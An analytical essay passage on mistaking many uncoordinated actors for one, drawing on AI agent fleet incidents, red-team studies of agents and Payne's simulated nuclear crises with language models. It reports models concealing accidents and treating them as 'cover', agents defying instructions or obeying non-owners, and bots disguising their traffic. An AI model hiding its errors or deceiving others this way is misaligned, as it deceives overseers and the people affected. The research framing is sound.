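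Those agents were coordinating, so their behaviour was more than a resemblance between copies. But that does not mean that OpenAI directed the coordination, or that every group of OpenAI agents belongs to one larger group. Headlines make both inferences easy. *Thousands of OpenAI AI agents went rogue, took over German website* (2026), an AFP report in the Jamaica Observer, at least made clear that the agents had defied their instructions. Deutscher's *Researchers link more cyberattacks to OpenAI agent swarm* (2026) used the singular "swarm", and a reader who had seen both headlines could easily have imagined one swarm moving from target to target.

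In October, a single criminal used a fleet of AI agents to attack more than 100 companies, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Man Hires Swarm of AI Agents to Go on Epic Hacking Spree*. Each victim could see only its own attack, so the danger was mistaking one campaign for a hundred separate crimes, which is the opposite of the unitary-actor error.

The same month, people began calling a wave of reported cyber incidents "Black October", according to The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026). The name makes the incidents sound like a single event. AI had made it easier for anyone to find flaws in software, so the incidents may have shared that cause even if different attackers carried them out independently.

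Even an agent's label can be misleading. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that attackers testing stolen passwords at one online marketplace had disguised 414,210 visits as AI agent traffic, while a genuine AI agent had posed as an ordinary desktop browser. A security team that sorted visitors by label would have counted the attackers as part of the AI fleet and left out the real agent.

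## Whether AI agents will make the error themselves

Some of the observers who must work out who is behind a fleet will be AI agents themselves. Payne (2026) notes in *AI Arms and Influence* that defence ministries and intelligence agencies are already exploring the use of AI to analyse intelligence and plan for how a crisis might unfold.

There is a simple argument that AI agents will make the unitary-actor error. They learn from text that describes states and companies as if they were persons. They see what other agents do but not how those agents are organized, and they act so fast that they have little time to ask. So they will infer plans that don't exist. Each step of this argument is plausible but open to a reasonable objection.

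### The argument step by step

A language model learns by predicting enormous amounts of text, and writing about politics and business is full of phrases like "Moscow decided". Some headlines use "China" to refer to six Chinese companies. A model trained on millions of such sentences might well describe ten unrelated agents as a single actor with a purpose.

But models also learn from Allison and Jervis, and from histories that explain who ordered what. If you ask a current model why two border posts opened fire on the same day, it will usually suggest an accident or a nervous local commander as well as a plan. It's less clear what a model does when nobody asks for alternatives. In one of Payne's simulated nuclear crises, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote, unprompted, that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for a first strike, and it chose to de-escalate. In another game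 it recognized the same kind of spiral and escalated massively anyway, so knowing Jervis's ideas evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will act on them.

The next step, that agents cannot see how others are organized, is mostly true. An agent usually sees only a name and some messages, and often can't even tell who is behind a request it receives. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts, a chat server and the ability to run commands on their own machines. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks trying to make them fail. Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners, and the agents were also vulnerable to people posing as their owners. Shapira and colleagues warn against treating a displayed identity as verified authority.

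These agents were confused about who had the right to give them orders, which is different from overestimating how united a rival is. But their confusion makes it harder for observers to tell who is behind an attack. Suppose a stranger talks three agents, each with a different owner, into flooding a website with requests. An agent guarding the website might correctly infer that there was one plan but attribute it to the three owners working together instead of to the stranger.

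The study does not show how often agents get this wrong. The researchers were looking for failures, and a single failure is enough to prove that a weakness exists. The agents also resisted some attempts to make them fail, including one that used social engineering.

The objection to this step is that an agent that doesn't know a group's structure should be uncertain about it, not assume that the group is united. If it cannot tell how many people are behind ten accounts, it should say so. It may also know that copies of one model behave alike, and so give less weight to the resemblance than a person would.

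Two agents can exchange hundreds of messages before a person has read the first, but an agent can also list five explanations for an incident within seconds. It can also wait, if its operator lets it. The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied had two ways of acting without a prompt, one of which woke them every 30 minutes. They very rarely used these to pursue goals of their own and kept asking their owners for instructions, though faults in the scheduling software may explain some of this. An owner may also know no more about the other side than the agent does. The worry about speed is more convincing in computer security or markets, where an agent that stops to ask may lose data or money.

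Even if the argument is right about all of this, it doesn't show that agents will overestimate coordination. An agent with little information or time will often be wrong, but it could just as easily mistake a coordinated campaign for a coincidence. Only the claim about training text gives a reason to expect errors in one direction, and that text shows people both overestimating and underestimating coordination.

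Correlated error seems to be a greater danger with AI observers than with human ones. If a hundred companies use the same model to monitor their networks, and the model tends to classify activity as planned, all hundred may report a plan on the same day. Someone who reads the reports could mistake them for a hundred independent confirmations, when the observers' judgements are correlated, like the behaviour of the agents they watch.

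### Accidents in simulated nuclear crises

Payne's simulation is the closest thing so far to a test. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action. The action did not have to match the announced intention, and neither player saw the other's choice until both had moved.

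The players chose from a ladder of 30 actions that ran from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. They saw only descriptions of the actions, but Payne scored each one on a scale from −95 to 1000. When a player chose an action at the level of nuclear signaling or above, the software sometimes replaced it with one that was one to three rungs higher. The chance was 5% if the player had rated the risk of miscalculation as low, 10% if medium and 15% if high. The replacement represented an accident, which could be a miscommunication, a technical failure or an unauthorized act. The player whose action was replaced learned that the change was unintended, but the rival saw only the higher action.

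Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, on 46 turns altogether. The software notified players of their own accidents and prompted them to consider saying so, but no player ever disclosed one. Some saw an advantage in silence. Claude wrote that an accident its rival did not know about might "provide cover" for deliberate nuclear posturing. Gemini planned to exploit the impression that it was more reckless than it was. Khrushchev had also kept quiet after Anderson's death, whereas Kennedy told him that Maultsby's flight was an accident.

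According to Payne, the models took their rivals' accidents for deliberate aggression. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent had a "consistent escalation bias". After another, Gemini wrote that Claude was "willing to shatter international norms". Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to blame character rather than circumstances. Any model that had already had an accident knew that they happened in this game, and could have considered whether its rival had them too.

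It is less clear how unreasonable these readings were. Gemini complained that Claude had gone beyond its stated intentions in four of the last five turns. If each turn had a 15% chance of an accident, the chance of four or more accidents in five turns would be about 1 in 450. So Gemini was almost certainly right that Claude had intended most of these escalations, even though Gemini misread the accident.

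Across the whole tournament, Payne's figures imply that players took about 650 actions, and that roughly 105 of them went at least 50 points beyond what the player had announced. Even if all 46 accidents were among those 105, more than half of the excesses were deliberate. A player that knew only that its rival had exceeded an announcement by that much should have thought a deliberate act more likely, but should also have allowed a substantial chance of an accident, perhaps as high as 44%.

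The game's design encouraged suspicion. When a nuclear-level action went far beyond what a player had announced, the rival saw a reminder for several turns in a panel headed "significant past deceptions", which could list accidents as well as bluffs. One side's briefing also described the opposing leader as erratic and prone to dramatic escalation. A player that called an accident deliberate may therefore have been repeating what it had read in the game. Payne quotes examples of the misreadings but does not count how many of the 46 accidents the rivals misread.

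One model wrote that its opponent's mismatched signals suggested either deliberate deception or poor impulse control, and added that "we should assume the former". Both explanations are about a single leader's character, and they leave out the possibility that the opponent had not chosen the action at all. The model may have assumed deception as a precaution rather than believed it, but the wording is ambiguous.

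The models also made the opposite mistake. Claude often deliberately went further than it had announced, especially once nuclear weapons were involved. GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration" and suggested that Claude might be unable to control its own escalation. In another game, Claude concluded that GPT-5.2's leadership was "trapped by domestic constraints". GPT-5.2 was the entire government and had no such constraints, although Claude's briefing had mentioned influential advisers. Claude won that game despite misunderstanding why its rival kept backing down.

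The three models also had no shared tendency to overestimate their rivals' aggression. On average, GPT-5.2's forecasts were 43 points less aggressive than its rivals' actual moves, Gemini's were 55 points too aggressive, and Claude's were nearly right.

Two of the three strategic nuclear wars in the tournament were accidents. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and several limited nuclear strikes in the other, and the software raised both to all-out war. Both games ended immediately, so the rival never had to interpret what had happened.

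The study's most important limit is that each side really was one player, so a model that pictured the rival state as a single mind was correct. The study can show that a model mistook an accident for a plan, but not that it mistook many decision-makers for one. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and companies have since replaced all three models.

### How models judge motives

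Better evidence is hard to find. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) screened 79,954 papers and found only 12 that evaluated AI on statecraft. Five tested it on real foreign policy, and seven used substitutes such as games. More research examines how models judge the motives of individuals, and some of it suggests the models are too charitable rather than too suspicious.

*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) used a story about a doctor who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatments he never gave. The doctor reports the colleague in some versions and keeps quiet in others. Models and people rated how far various motives explained what the doctor did. When the doctor reported the colleague, the models rated concern for others higher than people did, and self-interest and a wish to harm lower. The models included four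 2026 models from Anthropic, one of which was Claude Fable 5.1.

Asking for ratings can suggest an answer, so Wu and Shi also had one model, Google's Gemma 4 12B, complete a sentence about why a whistleblower in a similar story acted. People who answered in their own words mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues in 8.5% to 16.3% of cases, depending on the version. Gemma did so in at most 1%. But when Wu and Shi added a sentence saying the whistleblower had a grudge, Gemma mentioned such a motive in 55% to 93% of its answers.

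To check whether Gemma had detected malice in the original story without reporting it, Wu and Shi trained simple classifiers to detect each motive in the model's internal activity. The classifiers found little sign of hostile motives in the original story, roughly matching the model's ratings. When the story explicitly stated a wish to harm, both the internal signal and the rating rose. So the model does not seem to have detected malice that it left out of its ratings.

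The experiment concerned one doctor, and a whistleblower is a sympathetic figure, so the result may not apply to fleets or governments. It still counts against the idea that models assume hostility by default. It also suggests that they may become suspicious when given a hostile motive, since one sentence about a grudge changed most of Gemma's answers. An agent guarding a network will often have instructions that describe attackers and their aims, much as Payne's players had briefings about a dangerous rival. Such an agent may readily see hostile motives because its operator has given it a reason to.

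Harmful results may also make an act look more intended. Suppose a manager approves a profitable project, knowing that it will affect the environment but not caring. People tend to call that effect intentional if it is bad but not if it is good, a pattern known as the Knobe effect. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) tested models for it before and after fine-tuning, the training that follows a model's initial training on text. Before fine-tuning, the models rated good and bad side effects about equally intentional. Afterwards, all of them showed a stronger Knobe effect. People gave bad side effects an average intentionality rating of 7.62 and good ones 4.47.

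This partly undermines the claim that the error comes from reading about states as persons. If fine-tuning strengthens the habit, then how a company trains its models matters as well as the text they start from. The habit also matters for incidents between fleets, because observers investigate the ones that did some damage, and an agent with a strong Knobe effect would be more likely to call a harmful side effect deliberate than an equally unplanned helpful one.

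These findings don't settle whether models overestimate unity. A model could believe that ten agents all mean well and still think they are following one plan. Researchers could adapt the method in *Inferring Latent Intentions* (2026), which tests how well language models infer hidden intentions in groups of interacting agents. The model proposes explanations for what it has observed, then works out whether the evidence supports them. To test for the unitary-actor error, the explanations would have to include several owners with different aims, as well as different possible aims for a single owner.

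### Programs that assume an alliance

Some game-playing programs deliberately treat their opponents as a single enemy. In a game with three or more players, a program has to predict what each of the others will do. A common method, called max^n, assumes that every player tries to get the best score for itself. Sturtevant and Korf (2000), in *On Pruning Techniques for Multi-Player Games*, described a simpler alternative they called "paranoid", which assumes that all the other players have allied against the program.

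Suppose three players share ten points. Player 1 can make a safe move, which ends the game, or a bold one, after which Player 2 decides how it ends. Under the paranoid rule, Player 1 judges each ending by its own score minus the other two players' combined score.

| What happens | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Paranoid value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays safe | 3 | 4 | 3 | −4 |
| Player 1 is bold, and Player 2 looks after herself | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
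| Player 1 is bold, and Player 2 makes a sacrifice | 2 | 2 | 6 | −6 |

If Player 1 uses max^n, it reasons that Player 2 would rather have 4 points than 2, so it makes the bold move and expects 5 points. A paranoid Player 1 assumes that Player 2 will do whatever is worst for Player 1, even though Player 2 would get 2 fewer points and only Player 3 would benefit. It expects a value of −6 from the bold move and −4 from the safe one, so it plays safe and gets 3 points.

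If Player 2 is out for herself, the paranoid player loses 2 points by playing safe. If she is allied with Player 3, playing safe saves 1 point. Let *q* be the probability of an alliance. The bold move is worth 5(1 − *q*) + 2*q* = 5 − 3*q* on average, and the safe move is always worth 3, so playing safe is better only when *q* is above 2/3. This threshold works like the one for punishing a rival.

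*Multi-Player Games* (Sturtevant, 2003) gives an example from Hearts, a card game in which players try to avoid taking points. One option gives a player no points if everyone looks after themselves, but 6 if an opponent accepts 13 points to make that happen. The other option is certain to give the player 5. A program using the paranoid rule assumes the opponent will accept the 13 points, so it chooses the certain 5. Most people would take the risk, because hardly anyone would accept 13 points for someone else's benefit.

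The assumption does no harm in games where players cannot gain by working together. If Player 2 had no way to make the sacrifice, both methods would choose the bold move. The assumption is most misleading when opponents could hurt the player at their own expense but have no reason to.

Programmers accept this risk because treating all opponents as one enemy saves computation. In a two-player game, a program can stop examining a move as soon as it finds one reply that makes the move worse than an alternative. This shortcut works much less well when several opponents each pursue their own score. In Sergeant Major, a three-player card game, Sturtevant and Korf found that the paranoid reduction examined about a third as many positions as the best of the other techniques they compared. Examining fewer positions for each move lets a program look further ahead, which may make up for the false assumption.

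How well the paranoid method, which assumes that all opponents are allied against the player, performs depends on the game. Cohen-Solal (2026), in *Study and Improvement of Search Algorithms in Multi-Player Perfect-Information Games*, compared several methods on eight games, with at least 2,700 matches per method on each game. The opponents always used max^n. A win counted as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, so a player evenly matched with its three opponents would average about −0.50. The paranoid method was among the best on four games. On Quadrothello, a four-player version of Othello, it averaged −0.81, so it won at most about one match in ten, while max^n averaged −0.48. Over all eight games, both averaged about −0.33.

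These programs had ten seconds for each move. With only one second, max^n did better on average than the paranoid method. Cohen-Solal suggests that with so little time, looking further ahead matters less and no longer makes up for the paranoid method's bias. So time pressure alone is not a good reason to assume an alliance. The best method on average was Cohen-Solal's own. It assumes that each player pursues its own score, and it spends its time on the most promising lines of play.

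Sturtevant also found a compromise effective, in which the program assumes that opponents look after themselves but, when two moves are equally good for them, choose the one that is worse for the program. In Hearts, for instance, if a player would do equally well by dumping the queen of spades on the program or on someone else, the program expects to get it. The same rule seems sensible for an agent that doesn't know whether others are working together. It should prepare for harm they could do without hurting themselves, and be slower to expect harm that requires one of them to make a sacrifice for the rest.

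Someone who writes a paranoid game program knows that the alliance it assumes may not exist. A language-model agent could adopt the same assumption as a precaution and later mistake it for a finding, as officials can when they find an assumption in an old file. The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied kept long-term notes and could edit them, so an assumption they wrote down could look like an established fact a week later.

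### An experiment that would settle it

Payne varied whether a player had chosen an act. To test for the unitary-actor error itself, researchers should hold the observed acts fixed and vary how many decision-makers produced them.

The researchers could simulate many fleets of ten agents, like those that collected prices from a shop's website. In half of the fleets, one operator would direct all ten agents. In the other half, the agents would belong to ten separate owners who had bought the same software. The two kinds of fleet will often leave identical traces, with the same requests at the same times. The researchers would keep only records that are equally likely to come from either kind. They would then show each record to a model, explain that half of all fleets have a single operator, and ask how likely it is that this fleet does.

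The right answer is always 50%. An average answer of 70% would show the unitary-actor error, and an average of 30% would show the opposite error. The model should be told how common each kind of fleet is, because otherwise almost any answer would be defensible as a reasonable guess about the world.

The researchers could then add a clue, such as what happened when the shop blocked three of the agents. Suppose the other seven take over the blocked agents' work in 90% of fleets with one operator, but in only 10% of fleets with separate owners. If the seven do not take over the work, the probability of a single operator falls from 50% to 10%. A model that still answered 50% would be overestimating the chance of a single operator by ignoring the clue, while an answer of 1% would give the clue too much weight.

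Some fleets should also have two operators who control five agents each, and others five operators who control two each. Real groups are often divided into a few factions, and a model that can tell one operator from ten might still mistake two rivals for one operator. In some single-operator fleets, an agent should malfunction, so that the model has to recognize a stray act in a group that is centrally controlled.

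Researchers should first ask the model to explain in its own words what happened. Gemma rarely mentioned malice until the story gave it a reason to, and a question about "the plan" might suggest that there was one. The researchers should ask separately about intention, authority, the plan and the decision-maker only after the model has given its own account.

Small changes to the same records would test each step of the argument that agents will make the error:

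- To test the effect of language, some versions would name a company or a country where others list ten account numbers.
- To test the effect of haste, some models would have to answer at once, while others could reason at length.
- To test the effect of hidden structure, some versions would reveal who owns a few of the agents.
- To see whether the remedy is easy, the researchers would ask some models to list three explanations before answering.

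People should judge the same records. If they also answered 70%, the models would have either picked up the mistake from people or arrived at it independently. If people answered 50%, the difference would have to be explained by something about the models or their training.

The variety of the records matters more than their number. If a model's answers typically vary by about 25 percentage points, the average over 200 records has a standard error of about 1.8 points, which is precise enough to detect a bias of 10 points. But 200 nearly identical records would mostly measure the same response repeatedly. The researchers would need records from several settings and models from several companies.

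A harder version could use Payne's simulation, since he has published the code. Three models would share control of one state. One would command the army, one the navy and one the foreign ministry, and none could read the others' reasoning. Observer models would see a turn from one of these games and a matching turn from a game where one model controlled the whole state. Each comparison would have to end after that turn, because the observer's reply would change what the two governments did next.

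This would still be a simulation, and a model that does well in it might do worse when defending a real network. But the researchers would know who made each decision, which historians of real crises often do not. They could also repeat the test with each new model.

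## Ways to find out, and to show, who is acting

People who have to respond to an incident today cannot rerun it with a different number of decision-makers, but they can avoid settling too early on one reading of the evidence. They can also ask the other side what happened, though this helps only if they have some reason to believe the answer.

### Arguing for the other reading

Jervis doubted that one person could give unpopular explanations a fair hearing. He advised leaders to keep devil's advocates, people who examine the same evidence to defend a different conclusion. He thought they would do it better if they believed their case and had a stake in it. In 1962 several ships with unusually large hatches sailed to Cuba riding high in the water, which meant their cargo was bulky but light, as missiles are. Jervis thought only someone trying to prove that Moscow would take great risks was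 likely to notice this.

To guard against the unitary-actor error, a leader needs someone whose job is to argue that nobody at the top ordered the incident. When the ExComm heard that Anderson's plane had been shot down over Cuba, such a person might have asked which officers there could fire without calling Moscow.

Jervis also wanted leaders to decide beforehand what evidence would count against their beliefs. An official who has written that a plan will bring a second attack within two days will find it harder to explain away a week without one. Jervis admits that his safeguards would take people from other work and cause more quarrels. A leader can also appoint a devil's advocate for show, ignore him, and feel more confident for having heard both sides.

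### Forty cancellations

Heuer turned similar advice into a procedure, the analysis of competing hypotheses. It is meant to keep analysts from settling on a favourite explanation because of evidence that fits others equally well. For example, a high temperature shows a doctor that a patient is ill, but not with which illness.

In Heuer's procedure, the analyst lists every reasonable explanation across the top of a table and the evidence down the side. She takes one piece of evidence at a time, asks how well it fits each explanation, and discards any that fits them all equally. She then compares the explanations, mainly by looking for evidence against each.

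Suppose a company called Northgate sells AI purchasing agents to restaurants, and forty agents bearing its name cancel their orders with a food wholesaler on the same day. The wholesaler's manager suspects that Northgate is trying to force her prices down. But a fault in Northgate's software could also be responsible, or forty restaurants could have reacted separately to a news report about the wholesaler's hygiene.

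Heuer suggests that analysts may put a number in each cell: if this explanation were true, how likely would I be to see this evidence? The manager's estimates are:

| Evidence | Northgate's plan | Software fault | Separate customers, same news |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forty cancelled within an hour | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Northgate denies ordering it | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Other developers' agents ordered as usual | 90% | 90% | 10% |
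| It began just after a Northgate software update | 60% | 90% | 10% |
| Some agents tried to cancel orders already delivered | 10% | 50% | 10% |

The speed of the cancellations probably alarmed the manager most, but neither that nor Northgate's denial helps her choose between the explanations. The behaviour of other developers' agents counts heavily against the news report as the cause, because their customers would have read it too. The update also counts against the news report, but it does little to distinguish a fault from a plan, because Northgate could have used the update to send instructions. The best evidence against a plan is the attempt to cancel delivered orders, which would put no pressure on the wholesaler.

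If the manager initially thinks the three explanations are equally likely, she can multiply the numbers in each column, leaving out the two rows that have the same number in every column. This gives 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.054 for a plan, 0.405 for a fault and 0.001 for separate customers. Dividing each by their total gives probabilities of about 12%, 88% and less than 1%. The calculation assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent under each explanation.

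Heuer also tells analysts to check how much their answer depends on one or two pieces of evidence. Suppose the wholesaler's own website had mistakenly shown the delivered orders as open. Any agent might then have tried to cancel them, so the manager should drop that row, which raises the probability of a plan to 40%. She should also decide what to watch for next. A fault becomes more likely if the restaurants reorder once Northgate withdraws the update, and a plan becomes more likely if all forty move to the same rival wholesaler.

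She has left out the possibility that somebody else was using Northgate's name. She has no evidence of this, but Heuer advises analysts to ask whether they would expect to see evidence if it were true. In 1998 American intelligence reported no indication that India would soon test nuclear weapons, before India tested them. A government hiding its preparations would have left few indications.

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, tested Heuer's procedure on 50 British intelligence analysts. Half of them, chosen at random, had just learned the procedure and had to use it. All 50 estimated how likely a detained man was to belong to each of four tribes, using 12 clues and figures for how common each clue was in each tribe. The group using the procedure was better at recognizing which clues were useful, but its estimates were slightly less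 accurate than the other group's.

One likely reason is the scoring. In the version that intelligence agencies teach, analysts add up only the evidence against each hypothesis, so a hypothesis with four strong points for it and one strong point against it ranks below one with almost no evidence either way. The procedure also has no step for considering how common each explanation is. If faults cause such floods of cancellations three times as often as plans do, the manager's 40% falls to about 18%.

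Most of the untrained analysts drew a similar table unprompted, so the experiment does not show that the table is useless. The experiment also supplied all four hypotheses in advance, so it did not test what may be the most valuable step for someone prone to the unitary-actor error, which is thinking of the software fault at all. Mandel and colleagues got better results by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to be consistent, for instance by making them add up to 100%, and then averaging several analysts' answers. This reduced the average error by 61%.

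### Asking the other side

The manager can telephone Northgate. Kennedy and Khrushchev had to rely on slow diplomatic channels in October 1962, and two months later the United States proposed a direct link. According to Miller's *Nuclear Hotlines* (2020), the United States warned in its proposal that governments can easily mistake accidents and unauthorized acts for deliberate ones. The two countries signed an agreement in June 1963, and the hotline opened on 30 August with a pair of teletype machines.

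The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) required each government to keep the link working continuously and to deliver the other leader's messages promptly to its own leader. It did not require either government to explain its actions or tell the truth.

During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American carrier aircraft were flying to the scene only to investigate. According to a historical note published with another copy of the memorandum, the United States used the line that month to prevent misunderstanding of fleet movements. Johnson explained the flight before anyone in Moscow had to guess its purpose, whereas Kennedy had said nothing about Maultsby until Khrushchev complained. Johnson's message probably helped, though nobody knows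 what the Soviets would have concluded without it.

Two days later Kosygin used the same line to threaten military action if Israel did not stop fighting within hours. He complained that Johnson's information about Israel ceasing its attacks in Syria "is not borne out". Johnson responded by moving the Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. Miller concludes that a hotline can worsen a crisis as well as calm it, depending on the messages leaders send, and that a dishonest leader could use it to deceive.

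Stray acts raise another difficulty, because a leader may not know what even his own forces have done. Kosygin was complaining to Johnson about an army that Johnson did not command, but Maultsby's plane was American. If Khrushchev had been able to ask Kennedy about it while it was still over Chukotka, Kennedy might have honestly denied that any American plane was there, and the denial would have looked like a lie.

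The two navies set up a channel for more ordinary incidents with the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement. In the late 1960s their ships had bumped into each other, and ships and aircraft on both sides had made threatening moves. According to the Federation of American Scientists, crews must not simulate attacks on the other side's ships or interfere with its formations, and they must use accepted signals when manoeuvring nearby. Each navy normally gives three to five days' notice of actions that might endanger ships or aircraft. The navies exchange information about incidents through their attachés in the two capitals and meet once a year to review how the agreement is working.

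These rules make some unauthorized acts easier to recognize. Before 1972, a mock attack might have been a captain showing off or following orders from Moscow. Afterwards, it broke a rule the Soviet navy had accepted, so the Americans could ask its admirals whether the captain had disobeyed them. If such attacks then stopped, the Americans would know that the admirals were able and willing to prevent more, though not who had ordered the earlier ones.

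*We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) reports that roughly this happened. John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said in 1983 that when Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next annual meeting "and those practices stopped". The Americans also changed how their own aircraft approached Soviet bombers. In 1985 Lehman said that incidents were well down from the 1960s and early 1970s. His remarks include no figures, and better relations in the 1970s may explain some of the decline. But relations had been bad for several years by 1985, which suggests that the agreement itself had some effect.

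The agreement faced a difficult test in the spring of 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The US Navy complained of eight incidents involving the *Harlan County*, a ship it had sent to watch a Soviet exercise, and considered postponing the annual meeting. The meeting went ahead after a Pentagon legal adviser argued that it was the proper place to seek redress, but the Americans refused most of the usual hospitality in protest at the invasion. Winkler recounts that the Soviet delegates kept pointing out that it was not the Soviet Navy that had invaded Afghanistan. They evidently minded being taken for the whole Soviet government.

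Privacy seems to have made it easier for officials to admit fault. According to a 2023 U.S. Naval Institute article, a Soviet admiral conceded at a meeting in the mid-1980s that one of his pilots had violated the agreement, and promised to punish him. The article contrasts this with the publicity over a Chinese fighter's close approach to an American bomber, and expresses doubt that a Chinese admiral would now admit to bad piloting. A government that accuses a rival in public should therefore infer less from the lack of an admission.

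The same article quotes Admiral Samuel Paparo, who believed that Chinese forces had "been directed to be more aggressive". He may well have been right, because a lasting pattern is better evidence of policy than a single incident. But such a pattern could also develop if pilots copied colleagues who had gone unpunished.

### What makes a disavowal believable

A disavowal is easy to fake because a guilty leader can say the same words as an innocent one. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival's leaders ordered an attack. If leaders deny 90% of the attacks they ordered and 95% of those they did not order, a denial should lower the observer's estimate only to about 49%.

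Punishing someone is more convincing because it is riskier for a guilty leader. An officer punished for obeying may reveal his orders, and his colleagues will hesitate to obey the next ones. Suppose leaders punish someone after 60% of stray acts but only 10% of ordered ones, and an observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that an act was ordered. A punishment lowers that probability to 14%. If nobody is punished, it rises to 69%, which is far from proof. Moscow, for example, punished nobody for the stray act that killed Anderson. Observers should also check that a punishment lasts, since a government can publicly dismiss an officer and promote him a year later.

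Compensation is weaker evidence. Israel apologized for attacking the *Liberty*, said its forces had mistaken it for an Egyptian ship, and paid nearly $7 million to the wounded and the families of the 34 dead. Some survivors still believe the attack was deliberate. A payment costs a guilty government about as much as an innocent one, so observers can learn little from it about who gave an order. But it makes staging repeated "accidents" less profitable.

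Records can settle more, especially if a machine made them before anyone knew they would matter. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Soviet leaders insisted that it had been spying for the Americans. Soviet divers recovered its flight recorders that autumn, but the authorities kept them secret until 1992. International investigators then examined the recordings and found no sign that the crew had known they were off course, which was evidence that they had strayed by mistake.

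Written orders are less reliable evidence, because leaders who want deniability avoid putting orders in writing. Opening the files is most convincing when outsiders can check that nothing is missing.

Even good evidence may fail to persuade, because people who consider a rival aggressive tend to reinterpret whatever contradicts their view. Jervis observes in *Deterrence and Perception* that such people often think the rival could easily prove them wrong if they were mistaken. He had suggested in 1968 that they reinterpret contrary evidence more easily when it arrives bit by bit than when it comes all at once. A government explaining a stray act should therefore send a brief warning immediately, as Johnson did, but release its records and announce any punishment together. Jervis also thought every government should have an office that works out how its actions look to others.

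Companies that run AI agents can follow much of this advice, but punishing one copy of a model achieves little if its replacement behaves the same way. Withdrawing a faulty update and paying for the damage would be more useful. Companies should also report accidents automatically instead of letting their agents decide whether to report them, since some models in Payne's games considered using their own accidents as cover.

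### Names and signatures for AI agents

The wholesaler's manager assumed that the forty agents came from Northgate because they sent that name. But a program can send any name, and the disguised requests that Cloudflare blamed on Perplexity used the name of an ordinary browser.

A digital signature is much harder to fake. The company running an agent creates a pair of linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it posts on its website. For each request, the agent's software uses the private key to compute a signature from details such as the time and the address of the site it is visiting. The site uses the public key to check that the signature matches. A thief who copied the signature could not use it on another site or the next day. A thief who stole the private key, however, could sign new requests as the company.

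OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests in this way in 2025. A website can use the signature to verify that a request came from ChatGPT's agent, but not to identify the user the agent was working for.

To show who its principal is, an agent needs the principal's signature as well as its own. For example, a restaurant owner could sign a statement that a particular agent may spend up to $2,000 a week with a named wholesaler until the end of the month. The agent would present the statement with each order, and the wholesaler would check both signatures. Similarly, in Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, customers sign "mandates" that set out what an agent may buy.

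These measures were piecemeal. In August 2026 Reid and colleagues listed agent identity standards among the things that were still missing and that the controls in their report depend on. Nobody can issue identities to every agent on the open internet. A government can require companies in its territory to label their agents, but anyone can download a model, run it at home and never apply for an identity. A missing label is therefore poor evidence of bad intentions, and a valid one shows only who has vouched for the agent.

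A label that names only the developer could make the unitary-actor error worse. The manager would see "Northgate" forty times, each with a valid signature, and become more confident that she was dealing with one company. The signatures would prove that the agents shared a maker, which she already believed, and reveal nothing about whether they shared a principal. A useful label needs at least five fields:

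| Field | What it records | What the manager might find |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Who made the agent | Northgate, for all forty |
| Operator | Who runs the agent and can stop it | Northgate for 31, a reseller for nine |
| Principal | For whom the agent acts | Forty different restaurants |
| Instance | Which running copy it is, and its software version | Forty copies, all with the new update |
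| Authority | What the principal has allowed it to do | 34 may place orders but not cancel them |

The restaurants may not want to tell a wholesaler who they are. If each customer had a code that stayed the same, the manager could see that forty principals were involved without learning their names. But whoever issues the codes must check that one customer has not registered forty times, because otherwise a single actor could appear to be many.

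With these labels, the manager could see that at least 34 agents had gone beyond what their principals allowed, so those restaurants had probably not decided to cancel. She still could not tell a software fault from a secret instruction by Northgate, because a company that overrode its customers' wishes would hardly record this on a label. Northgate could help by logging every instruction it sends to its agents and giving an outside party a daily hash of the log, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the log. If Northgate later showed her the log, the manager could check that nobody had rewritten it after the cancellations, but not that it included every instruction.
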